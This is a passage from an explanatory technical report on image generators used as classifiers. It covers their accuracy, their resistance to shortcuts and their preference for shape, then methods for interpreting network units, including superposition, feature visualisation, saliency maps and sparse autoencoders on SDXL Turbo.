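### The cost of trying every label

The denoiser has to run once per draw for each label. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels and 250 draws per label, classifying one photograph takes 250,000 runs, while an ordinary classifier needs one.

Discarding unlikely labels early reduces the number of runs needed. For 37 breeds of pet, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tried each label 25 times, kept the best five and tried those another 225 times. This takes 2,050 runs, or about 18 seconds on one graphics processor, instead of 9,250 runs. An ImageNet photograph still took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion.

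Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*, cut this to 0.03 seconds. They had a diffusion model generate 240 pictures of each category and used a separate network, DINOv2, to turn the pictures into embeddings. To classify a photograph, they compared its embedding with those of each category. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.4% to 71.4%, but it now depended on DINOv2 as well as the generator. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures from Stable Diffusion, it got only 18.9% on ImageNet. The two experiments used different generators and prompts, but the difference in accuracy suggests that DINOv2 contributed much of the 71.4%.

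### Results on ordinary photographs

Diffusion Classifier, using Stable Diffusion 2.0, correctly classified 61.4% of a sample of 2,000 ImageNet photographs. An early CLIP model scored 58.2%, and OpenCLIP, a larger model of the same type, scored 76.8%. The comparison is rough because these models learned from different data. Only 3.4% of the ImageNet test photographs would have passed the filters that selected Stable Diffusion's training images, mainly because most are too small. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also chose between two ways of measuring the error for each dataset, so the method was slightly tuned, although they describe it as having no settings to tune.

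A fairer comparison uses DiT, the diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie, which learned only from ImageNet. At its higher resolution, it classified 79.1% of photographs correctly, while a ResNet-101 scored 77.7% and the best vision transformer tested scored 81.2%. To reach that accuracy across 1,000 categories, DiT must have learned a good deal about how they differ.

DiT correctly classified 30.2% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, against 20.8% for the best ordinary classifier. But ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, and ordinary classifiers may share that network's mistakes more than a generator does, as Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge. DiT had no similar advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar photographs.

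### Do generators avoid shortcuts?

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested whether generators depend less on shortcuts than ordinary classifiers do. They trained all the models from scratch on the same labelled pictures, so that no model benefited from extra training data. They also chose settings without using information about the shortcuts.

The table gives accuracy on familiar pictures and on harder ones. For Waterbirds and the CelebA portraits, the harder pictures are the group the model does worst on, such as water birds on land. Camelyon contains microscope images of tissue, and the harder ones come from a hospital not in the training set. FMoW contains satellite images, and the harder ones come from later years and the region where the model does worst. The "best alternative" is the highest score among the standard classifier and three methods for reducing the effect of shortcuts.

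| Test | Standard, familiar | Generator, familiar | Standard, harder | Best alternative, harder | Generator, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

The gains on Waterbirds and Camelyon were large. On CelebA, the generator beat the best alternative by only half a point and did slightly worse than the standard classifier on familiar portraits.

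The generators had about 395 million weights, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, but larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. A more serious complication is that the network that compressed pictures for the generators had already learned from other images. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple compression calculated from each training set, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, but accuracy on the unfamiliar hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Their conclusion that the compression network has no consistent effect is fair across the datasets, but more than a third of the generator's lead on Waterbirds depended on the network.

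#### Why modelling the whole picture could help

Li, Kumar and Pathak's explanation is that a generator has to model the whole image. Once an ordinary classifier can identify a bird's label from the water behind it, it learns little more from that photograph, whereas a generator keeps learning from the beak and feathers because it still has to predict them.

Their gradient measurements on online comments also covered a generator that predicts text. Unlike the classifier's gradient, the generator's stayed about the same size on examples with and without the shortcut, and grew slightly during training. They also trained a classifier to predict the text as well as the label, to test whether this would help. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% of a classifier that predicted only the label. The generator reached 61.4% on that group, but was much less accurate overall,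 at 79.8% compared with 91.4%.

Learning every feature does not by itself prevent a model from relying on the wrong one. Li, Kumar and Pathak examined this in their artificial dataset, using a simple generative classifier that estimates how each feature is distributed in each class. When features vary independently within a class, the weight of each one is:

weight = difference between the class means / variance within a class

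The reliable feature has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Its variance is 0.0225, so its weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. Suppose the shortcut is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Its class means are then +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4. This is a twentieth of the reliable feature's weight. In the experiment, the shortcut had almost no effect on the generative classifier after as few as 16 training examples.

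This advantage depends on the reliable feature varying little within each class. If its standard deviation rises to 0.6, its variance is also 0.36, and its weight drops to 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's. In that case, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both familiar and harder examples. For the same reason, a generator may rely on the background if the background varies less than the animals.

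### Backgrounds and large objects

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) found that the generator Stable Diffusion 2 relied on backgrounds more than OpenCLIP, a CLIP-type model with the same text encoder. Altering the backgrounds of photographs from 20 categories reduced the diffusion model's accuracy far more than OpenCLIP's. In scenes with several objects, the diffusion model was also more likely to overlook a caption error about a small object when the caption matched a larger one.

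The scoring method probably contributes to both problems. It adds up errors across the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small animal. Modelling the whole picture may therefore help a generator learn the animal's features but also make its answer depend on the background.

The two studies made different comparisons, so they do not directly contradict each other. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generators on small labelled datasets and compared them with standard classifiers. Fathi and colleagues compared a generator trained on web captions, where an animal's name often comes with its usual surroundings, with another model trained on captions. Together, the studies show that being a generator does not by itself protect a model from shortcuts.

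Stable Diffusion did better than OpenCLIP at assigning properties to the right object. In pictures of two fruits in their natural colours, such as a strawberry and a banana, it gave the named fruit the other one's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. Fathi and colleagues report that it was also more often correct for all five other kinds of property they tested. In their own results, however, OpenCLIP did better on materials, where it was right 25.9% of the time and Stable Diffusion 7.9%.

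They also had the model redraw a picture of a table and a round clock from the caption "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. The model had information about squareness but applied it to the wrong object.

### Shape preference

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) ran the earlier test on generators, using pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. Stable Diffusion classified by shape rather than texture 93% of the time, and Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, 99% of the time, about as often as people.

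Much of this preference for shape may come from the noise that Diffusion Classifier adds to every picture it classifies, which hides fine texture before it hides overall shape. To test this, Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with the same kind of noise. Its shape preference rose from 21% to 57% on clean test pictures, and to 78% on noisy ones. An ordinary classifier can therefore acquire much of the preference without learning to generate pictures, and part of the preference depends on whether the test pictures are noisy.

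Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti, which generates a picture piece by piece without removing noise, chose the shape 92% of the time. CLIP, which isn't a generator, scored 80% with one prompt per category but 57% with 80 prompts. The models also differed in size, training data and text encoders, any of which could affect the result. The score also ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture, a weakness that Kim and colleagues identified.

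*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* provides more evidence that noise matters. VAR, which also generates without removing noise, did better than ResNets on ImageNet-A but had no clear advantage on other sets of unfamiliar pictures. DiT recognised sketches better than all but one of the ordinary classifiers. The study concludes that this robustness probably comes from training a model to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. This conflicts somewhat with Li, Kumar and Pathak's explanation, since their text generator also resisted shortcuts without removing noise. But recognising sketches and resisting shortcuts are different tests, and each explanation may be right for one of them.

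Jaini and colleagues also found that all three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects and had difficulty drawing an upside-down dog on request.

### Features at different noise levels

Researchers can also test the denoiser's activations for information about categories. They add noise to labelled photographs, run them through the network, record the activations at one layer and train a one-layer classifier to predict the labels from those activations. If this classifier does well on new photographs, the activations contain information about the categories.

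In several earlier studies, the activations were most useful at an intermediate noise level. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirm this pattern on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet pictures and offer an explanation in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*. In their simplified theory, each picture has a part typical of its class, with a variance of 1 in each direction, and weaker details with a variance of δ². The best denoiser keeps a share of each part equal to variance / (variance + σ²), the formula given earlier for the linear denoiser.

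If δ is 0.2, the denoiser keeps 99% of the class part and 80% of the other details at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.5, it keeps 80% of the class part but only 14% of the details, so the class stands out more clearly. At much higher noise, the denoiser can no longer identify the picture's class, and the activations become less useful again.

The pattern also depends on whether the model has begun to copy its training pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 4,096 pictures from CIFAR-10 and tested it repeatedly. While the model was producing new pictures, its activations were most useful at intermediate noise. Once it began to copy, this peak disappeared, and the activations were steadily less useful at higher noise levels. The highest accuracy across all noise levels also fell. A developer with little data could use this drop as a signal to stop training, although the evidence comes from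 small models and small pictures.

### Vision Banana

Most of these experiments used models from before 2025. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues tested a much more capable generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about a picture by drawing another picture, and called this version Vision Banana. For example, a user might ask it to colour every skateboard pure yellow, and a program then reads the answer from the colours.

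One test was Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which a model must assign each pixel to one of 19 categories, such as road, person or sky. For each category, the score is the area where the model's answer and the correct region overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If the answer covers 80 pixels, the correct region covers 100 and they share 70, the score is 70/110, or 64%. Vision Banana averaged 69.9% across the categories. SAM 3, a specialised model for outlining objects, scored 65.2%, and the best model trained on Cityscapes scored 84.2%.

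Gabeur and colleagues call this strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary internal representations and that fine-tuning only had to unlock them. They mixed the new examples into the generator's original training data at a very low rate and used no training pictures from the test datasets. Vision Banana could also colour "patterns on the wall", although its training for that task did not include such free-form descriptions. A small amount of fine-tuning seems unlikely to have taught the model from scratch what walls, people and roads look like.

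But fine-tuning can also add knowledge. The new examples included web pictures in which other models had marked the objects, so they showed where objects begin and end as well as how to colour them. Gabeur and colleagues do not say how many examples they used. They found that Vision Banana generates pictures about as well as the original model, which shows that fine-tuning preserved its earlier abilities, but it could still have added knowledge. A better test would train a network of similar size that had not learned to generate pictures on the same examples. Measuring accuracy after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples would also help, because a model that only needs to learn the answer format should improve very quickly.

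On another test, which requires a separate outline for each object, Vision Banana scored 47.5 with help from a language model that first checked whether the object was present. SAM 3 scored 54.1 without that help, but its training data included some from the same collection. Vision Banana also costs much more to run than specialised models.

### Information and how a model encodes it

A generator can classify images accurately even if it produces poor pictures. Suppose a good generator were altered so that, for every label, it produced static 99% of the time and its usual pictures 1% of the time. The probability it assigns to any real photograph would fall to about a hundredth of its previous value under every label, so the labels would keep the same ranking and the generator would classify just as accurately. Li, Kumar and Pathak saw a milder case during training, when a generator of portraits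 reached 90% accuracy while its pictures still had obvious flaws.

Classification accuracy also does not show how a network represents a category. Two denoisers that make the same predictions for every noisy picture and label will produce the same classifications, even if one has a single unit for "dog" and the other spreads the information over thousands of units. A classifier trained on the activations tests the network's internals more directly, but it can use information that the denoiser never uses. These tests can show that a generator has information distinguishing a beagle from a poodle, but not where that information is or what form it takes.

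## Why single internal units rarely match human concepts

A category would be easy to find inside a network if it had its own unit. A researcher could show the network many pictures, record every unit, and pick the one that was active only for dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal ImageNet classifier in which each unit would respond to one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some units in real networks come close to this, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic units have several possible causes, and more than one may apply in the same network.

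### Training does not reward readable units

The loss depends only on the network's output, so two networks that give the same output have the same loss, even if only one has units that match human concepts.

The update rule also tends to spread information over many units, because each step changes the weights from every active unit. If a cat picture activates 600 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last layer, one step changes 600 of the weights for "cat". A unit that responds to pointed ears will contribute to "cat", "fox" and several breeds of dog, and none of these classes needs a unit to itself. Neural collapse doesn't concentrate a class in one unit either, because it fixes the angles between the class directions but not how those directions line up with the units.

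Some units may respond to a single property that people have no word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not correspond to a human category. Suppose a unit responds to small dark discs on a pale background. The pictures that activate it most might show dogs' eyes, coat buttons and portholes. A person would probably call the unit polysemantic, although it responds to only one property. Since classifiers also use predictive patterns that people cannot see, the pictures that activate some units may have no visible theme.

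### Changing the axes

A later layer can often undo a change of axes, so a network can mix two concepts across two units without changing its answers. Suppose one unit measures fur (a), another measures wheels (b), and the next layer computes a score for "dog" as 2a − b. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

first unit = 0.71 × (a − b)

second unit = 0.71 × (a + b)

Each new unit responds to both fur and wheels. If the next layer's weights change from (2, −1) to (2.12, 0.71), the score stays the same for every picture. With fur at 1 and wheels at 0, for example, both units are 0.71 and the score is still 2.

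This works only if no other operation comes between the two layers. Most networks apply a nonlinear operation to each unit separately, such as setting negative numbers to zero. For a picture with wheels at 1 and fur at 0, this operation changes the first new unit from −0.71 to 0 and leaves the second at 0.71. A picture with fur and wheels both at 0.5 also gives 0 and 0.71. The next layer therefore receives the same values for both pictures, although their correct scores are −1 and 0.5. With the original axes, the operation loses no information because the amounts of fur and wheels are never negative.

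Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when an operation singles out its individual units in this way. Features are then more likely to line up with single units, but they may not.

The axes of a transformer's residual stream are also arbitrary. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and Barez and colleagues note that no operation there singles out individual units. Diffusion transformers are probably a partial exception, because their adaptive layer normalisation multiplies each unit by its own scale. These scales vary with the label and noise level, so no single change to the later weights could compensate for a change of axes across all of them.

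### Three features in two units

Superposition is the best-known explanation for polysemantic units. It means that a network stores more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours stored in two dimensions. The same arrangement works for any three features, such as fur, wheels and lettering, with directions 120 degrees apart:

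| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Lettering | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The second unit's activation rises with wheels, falls with lettering and is unaffected by fur. Anyone who studied only this unit would find that it responds to two unrelated things in opposite directions.

The overlap between two directions is their dot product. For fur and wheels it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs give the same result. The next layer can recover the features by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and setting negative results to zero.

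| Features present | First unit | Second unit | Fur read | Wheels read | Lettering read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because the overlaps are negative and the nonlinear operation removes them. When two features are present, each is recovered at half strength, though Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the two numbers still determine the strengths uniquely as long as no more than two features are present. When all three are present, the activations cancel, leaving the same two numbers as a picture with no fur, wheels or lettering.

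The scheme is therefore worthwhile only when features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. The network could instead give fur and wheels one unit each, give lettering none, and always output lettering's average value, p. The table compares the expected squared errors, which are 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the shared units and p × (1 − p) for the separate ones.

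| How often each feature occurs | Three features sharing two units | Two features stored, one dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pictures | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to store five artificial features in two units. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent features, or those that matter for safety, may need cleaner directions.

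Class labels are features that never occur together, because each ImageNet training picture has exactly one label. With three classes, neural collapse produces the same 120-degree arrangement.

With more units, the overlaps can be much smaller. For n features in d units, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a lower limit on the size of the largest overlap:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d × (n − 1)))

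For three features in two units the limit is 0.5, which the example reaches. For 2,048 features in 512 units it is about 0.04. Many small overlaps can still add up, so only a small number of features can be present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a simple read-out can identify nearly all random combinations of features if the combinations typically contain at most on the order of d / log n features. For the read-out to work on every combination, the maximum is on the order of √d. With d = 512 units and n = 2,048 features, these expressions equal about 67 and 23, but the results describe how the maximums grow and don't give exact counts.

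### Is superposition the cause in real networks?

Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks behave like noisy versions of much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit. But they say it is very unclear how closely their small networks, trained on artificial data, resemble real ones.

Polysemantic units alone do not show that a network has more features than units. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic units appeared even though the network had enough units for all its features. Researchers also can't check directly whether features outnumber units in a real network, because they have no independent count of the features.

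*Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Hollard and others of small vision networks with fewer than 1.5 million weights. In these networks, narrow layers and certain steep nonlinear operations increased the overlap between features, which limited how much accuracy improved with size. This fits the theory, but commercial image generators are far larger, and the study doesn't show how much of their polysemanticity has the same cause.

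### Further difficulties in diffusion models

Most research on single units has used classifiers, which process a picture once. A diffusion model uses the same units at every noise level. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations in a diffusion transformer differ considerably between noise levels. Adaptive layer normalisation adds to these differences, because its scales and shifts depend on the noise level. A unit that responds strongly to fur at low noise may therefore hardly respond to it at high noise. A researcher who tested only one noise level could misjudge what the unit does.

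Each unit also has a separate activation for every patch of the picture. With 256 patches and 50 denoising steps, one unit produces 12,800 activations for a single picture, and twice as many with classifier-free guidance. Averaging over the patches makes units easier to compare, but it can hide a strong response in one corner.

In a diffusion model, the caption and the picture affect the same activations. At high noise the picture contains almost no trace of a dog, so a unit that is active for the prompt "a dog" must be responding mainly to the caption. At low noise the same unit may be responding to fur in the picture. Joint attention mixes the two influences further. Researchers can separate them to some extent by pairing the same noisy picture with a matching caption, a wrong one and a blank one.

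A classifier also gives researchers a single score for "dog", from which they can work backwards to the units that raised it. A diffusion model outputs only a noise estimate. Its closest equivalent to that score is the difference between its noise estimates with and without the label "dog", which has as many numbers as the compressed picture and changes at every step.

### Drawing what a unit responds to

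To interpret a unit, researchers usually collect the training pictures that activate it most, or they make a new picture that activates it strongly. The second method is called feature visualisation. It uses the same procedure that produced the dumbbells with arms attached, but maximises the unit's activation instead of a class score.

The procedure needs careful tuning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that researchers developed it mainly on one classifier, GoogLeNet, and that no version is generally accepted for vision transformers. They also cite a demonstration by Geirhos and others (2023) that feature visualisations can be misleading.

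Feature visualisation can give a misleading picture of what a unit responds to in photographs, because it searches all possible pictures instead of only photographs. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two numbers: the amount of fur, which reaches 5 in the furriest photograph, and the strength of a zigzag pattern, which can reach 20 but is 0 in every photograph. Feature visualisation would tend to produce zigzags, although fur causes all of the unit's responses to photographs.

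### Testing units on people

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people could predict a unit's behaviour. For each unit, crowd workers saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. In some trials the example pictures were real photographs, and in others they came from feature visualisation.

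The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some learned from about 1 million ImageNet pictures, while two CLIP networks learned from 400 million LAION examples. The experiment covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed the quality checks.

Making networks larger or training them on more data made no practical difference to how easy they were to interpret. The researchers had thought scale might help because a larger network could give more features a unit of their own, and a network trained on more data might rely on features closer to those people use. With real photographs as examples, workers chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little variation between networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were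 harder. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers compared the two. Robust training made the visualisations more useful, but still less useful than photographs.

The 80% figure makes the units look easier to interpret than they are, because the two new photographs in that task came from the extremes of each unit's range. The researchers repeated the task for two networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 would activate a unit more strongly than one at that percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. An interpretation based on a unit's strongest responses may therefore be wrong for most of its other responses.

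A polysemantic unit can also score highly. If a unit responds to both dogs and buses, its nine strongest examples may include both, and a worker could then easily choose a bus over a landscape.

### Scoring millions of units automatically

The cost of human answers limited the experiment to a small sample of each network's units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the crowd workers with a program that compares the two new photographs with the examples using DreamSim, an image-similarity measure tuned to human judgements. A unit's score is the program's estimated probability of choosing correctly, averaged over 20 trials.

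For individual units, the correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.80. Random variation in the human answers limits this correlation to about 0.82, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers also tested the program by using it to pick very easy and very hard units in two networks before anyone had rated them. The answers of 236 new participants matched its predictions.

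They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks seems to come from a group of units that scored near chance, while the best units scored about equally well in every network.

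The researchers also tracked a ResNet-50's average score during training. It jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then fell while accuracy continued to improve. They suggest the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with complex ones that people find harder to recognise. Even before training, the network scored above chance, apparently because many of its randomly weighted units responded to colour. So a unit can score fairly well without representing anything the network has learned.

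Scores were higher in layers that were wide compared with the rest of their network. Superposition would produce this pattern, because fewer concepts have to share units when a layer has more of them, but width may also correlate with other properties, such as depth. Both studies tested networks that classify ImageNet pictures or were adapted to do so, so they don't measure how readable a diffusion model's units are.

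### Saliency maps

Another common tool, the saliency map, is a heat map of the parts of a picture that influenced one of the network's answers. The basic version computes how fast the class score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, then colours that pixel by the size of this gradient. For the two-pixel classifier from the start of the report, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the second pixel would always appear twice as important as the first.

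A convincing map may have little to do with what the network learned. One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones. The network can then no longer recognise dogs, so a map that explains its answers should change. According to Barez and colleagues, Adebayo and others showed in 2018 that some methods are insensitive to the network's weights. Such a map may only trace the strongest outlines in the picture, which often belong to the dog.

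Barez and colleagues also note that some maps change under input transformations that have no effect on the network, and that different methods can give very different maps for the same answer. They still consider such maps useful for a first check.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which pixels influenced the network's output. If it highlights a dog's muzzle, the network may have used the muzzle's shape, the texture of its fur or a pattern too faint for people to see. The map does not show which units encode these properties.

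### Readable units and readable directions

Some units do match human concepts. The best-known are curve detectors, which respond to curves in a particular orientation. They are common in the early layers of GoogLeNet, and Elhage and colleagues write that these units appear reliably in sufficiently advanced vision networks. Because sceptics questioned earlier claims about interpretable units, researchers have studied a few curve detectors in great detail. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes how later units build on curve detectors to represent more complex shapes.

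Units deeper in a network can match more abstract concepts. In 2021, Goh and others described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP's image network, including one that responded to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". This fits the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which the later layers of both CLIP networks were clearly easier to interpret than the early ones. The boundaries of such a concept are less clear, since the Spider-Man unit also responded to ordinary spiders. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a human brain cell that also responded to pictures of her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount.

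A more general explanation for the poor results is that readable features may lie along directions combining several units. In the three-feature example, the direction (−0.5, 0.87) stands for wheels, though neither unit does on its own. The next layer can read this direction in one step by using those numbers as weights, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues expect networks to store features this way. They also cite older findings about word embeddings, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers have found similar arithmetic in an earlier type of image generator.

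The tests on people cannot refute this idea because, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, the tests were based on the assumption that features line up with single units. The automatic score can rate any direction, but the evidence from it so far is weak. In a first test on a vision network, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic improvement when they replaced the network's units with directions from sparse autoencoders (covered in the next section).

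Directions are also much harder to find than units. Researchers can examine each unit in a layer of 2,048, but the layer has infinitely many directions, and the weights do not show which of them correspond to features.

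## Methods for finding readable features inside image generators

Researchers looking for features in a text-to-image generator can start by recording how much each word of the caption contributes to each patch of the image.

### Attention maps and editing directions

An attention map for "dog" shows what proportion of each patch's cross-attention goes to that word, usually averaged over several layers and denoising steps. If the proportion is 0.6 where the dog appears and 0.05 everywhere else, the map outlines the dog. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, credit Tang and others with showing that these maps work in U-Net generators such as Stable Diffusion. Tang's team named the method DAAM.

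These maps cover only the words in the caption, so if the model adds a lawn that the caption doesn't mention, the lawn has no map. A map for "dog" also does not show whether the information concerns fur, shape or pose. And the picture may hardly depend on a highlighted word, as Kong and colleagues found in one of their examples.

Other researchers look for editing directions in the U-Net's middle layer, where the picture is at its smallest. They shift the activations there along a fixed direction and check how the generated picture changes. According to Tinaz and colleagues, Park and others find such directions by calculating how much the middle activations change when the noisy picture changes slightly, then choosing the changes with the largest effects. A large effect may not have a simple meaning, so someone still has to look at the edited pictures to decide what changed. Tinaz and colleagues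 object that most of these techniques are designed for particular edits and reveal little about what else the activations contain.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder searches for thousands of directions at once, without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the generator's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, known as a dictionary. Researchers use it as follows:

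1. Generate many pictures and record the activations x of one layer, with one list of numbers for each patch.
2. Encode each list by multiplying it by a grid of weights W, which gives one strength for every direction in the dictionary. Set negative strengths to zero.
3. Keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.
4. Reconstruct the activations by multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results.
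5. Adjust the weights and the directions to make the reconstruction more accurate.
6. Name each direction from the pictures that activate it most.
7. Test the name by steering, which means changing the direction's strength during generation and checking whether the picture changes as the name suggests.

In symbols, with z for the strengths, f for the directions, and b and c for learned constants:

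z = the k largest entries of ReLU(W × (x − b) + c)

reconstruction = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + a small term for unused directions

ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero.

Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions from the earlier example, where two units represent fur, wheels and lettering. If the rows of W are the same directions, the constants are zero and k is 2, the strengths equal the values read in that example. The autoencoder exactly reconstructs a patch with only wheels. For a patch with both fur and wheels, it picks the right directions but gives each a strength of only 0.5, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the size of the original.

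The limit k favours readable directions. If the autoencoder could use every direction for every patch, many dictionaries would reconstruct the activations equally well, including ones that mix fur with wheels in a single direction. When it can use only a few directions per patch, it reconstructs the activations better if things that occur separately have their own directions.

### Specialised blocks in SDXL Turbo

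In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that makes a picture in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 blocks of layers that take in information from the caption. The researchers switched off each block in turn and chose the four whose removal changed the picture most.

They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the four blocks on the block's update, which is its output minus its input. The updates came from generating one-step pictures for 1.5 million captions. Each picture had 16 by 16 patches, which gave 384 million lists of 1,280 numbers for each block. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 5,120 directions, and the best autoencoders used 160 of them per patch.

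| Block | Apparent role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Switching it off changes the size, orientation and framing of objects |
| mid.0 | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | Steering has only subtle effects |
| up.0.0 | Local details | Directions respond to buttons, collars and tent tops |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Its directions produce texture-like pictures from an empty caption |

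The blocks also differ in how far their effects spread. When the researchers strongly weakened directions in up.0.1, the pixels changed by 125 on average where the direction was active and by 27 where it was not, on a scale up to 765. In down.2.1 the figures were 148 and 116, so those directions affected the whole picture. (The caption of the results table gives the two areas in the opposite order, which contradicts the text.)

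To name the directions, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o some unrelated pictures, a series of pictures with increasing activation, and the pictures with the strongest activation. They also gave it copies with the inactive areas hidden. This produced satisfactory names only for down.2.1. Some of those names are specific, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", and others are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure".

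They then tested each name by generating pictures from an empty caption with all the block's directions switched off except the named one. CLIP's similarity score between these pictures and the direction's name averaged 0.19, compared with 0.21 for pictures that activated the direction strongly and 0.12 for random pictures. This is good evidence that directions in down.2.1 help cause what their names describe.

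#### Moving features between pictures

Surkov and colleagues also built an editing benchmark, RIEBench. For each test, they generated two pictures from the same starting noise with captions that differed in one respect, such as a bunny in one and a pig in the other. After software outlined the animals, the researchers generated the bunny again, subtracting directions typical of the bunny and adding directions typical of the pig. A good edit moves the picture towards the new caption and changes little else.

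The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit and 296 examples, which the researchers checked by hand. For eight kinds, the autoencoder's directions gave a better trade-off than single units or a simpler method that transfers the whole difference in activations. They did not when deleting objects, because the object often moved to another spot instead. The simpler method was also highly effective, and the autoencoder's results approached those of the simpler method as more directions were transferred. The autoencoder therefore allows finer edits, but many edits can be made without it.

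The benchmark rarely selected directions from down.2.1, although steering them by hand had strong effects. This is probably because the two pictures in each test start from the same noise and have nearly the same caption, so their compositions differ little.

#### Other generators

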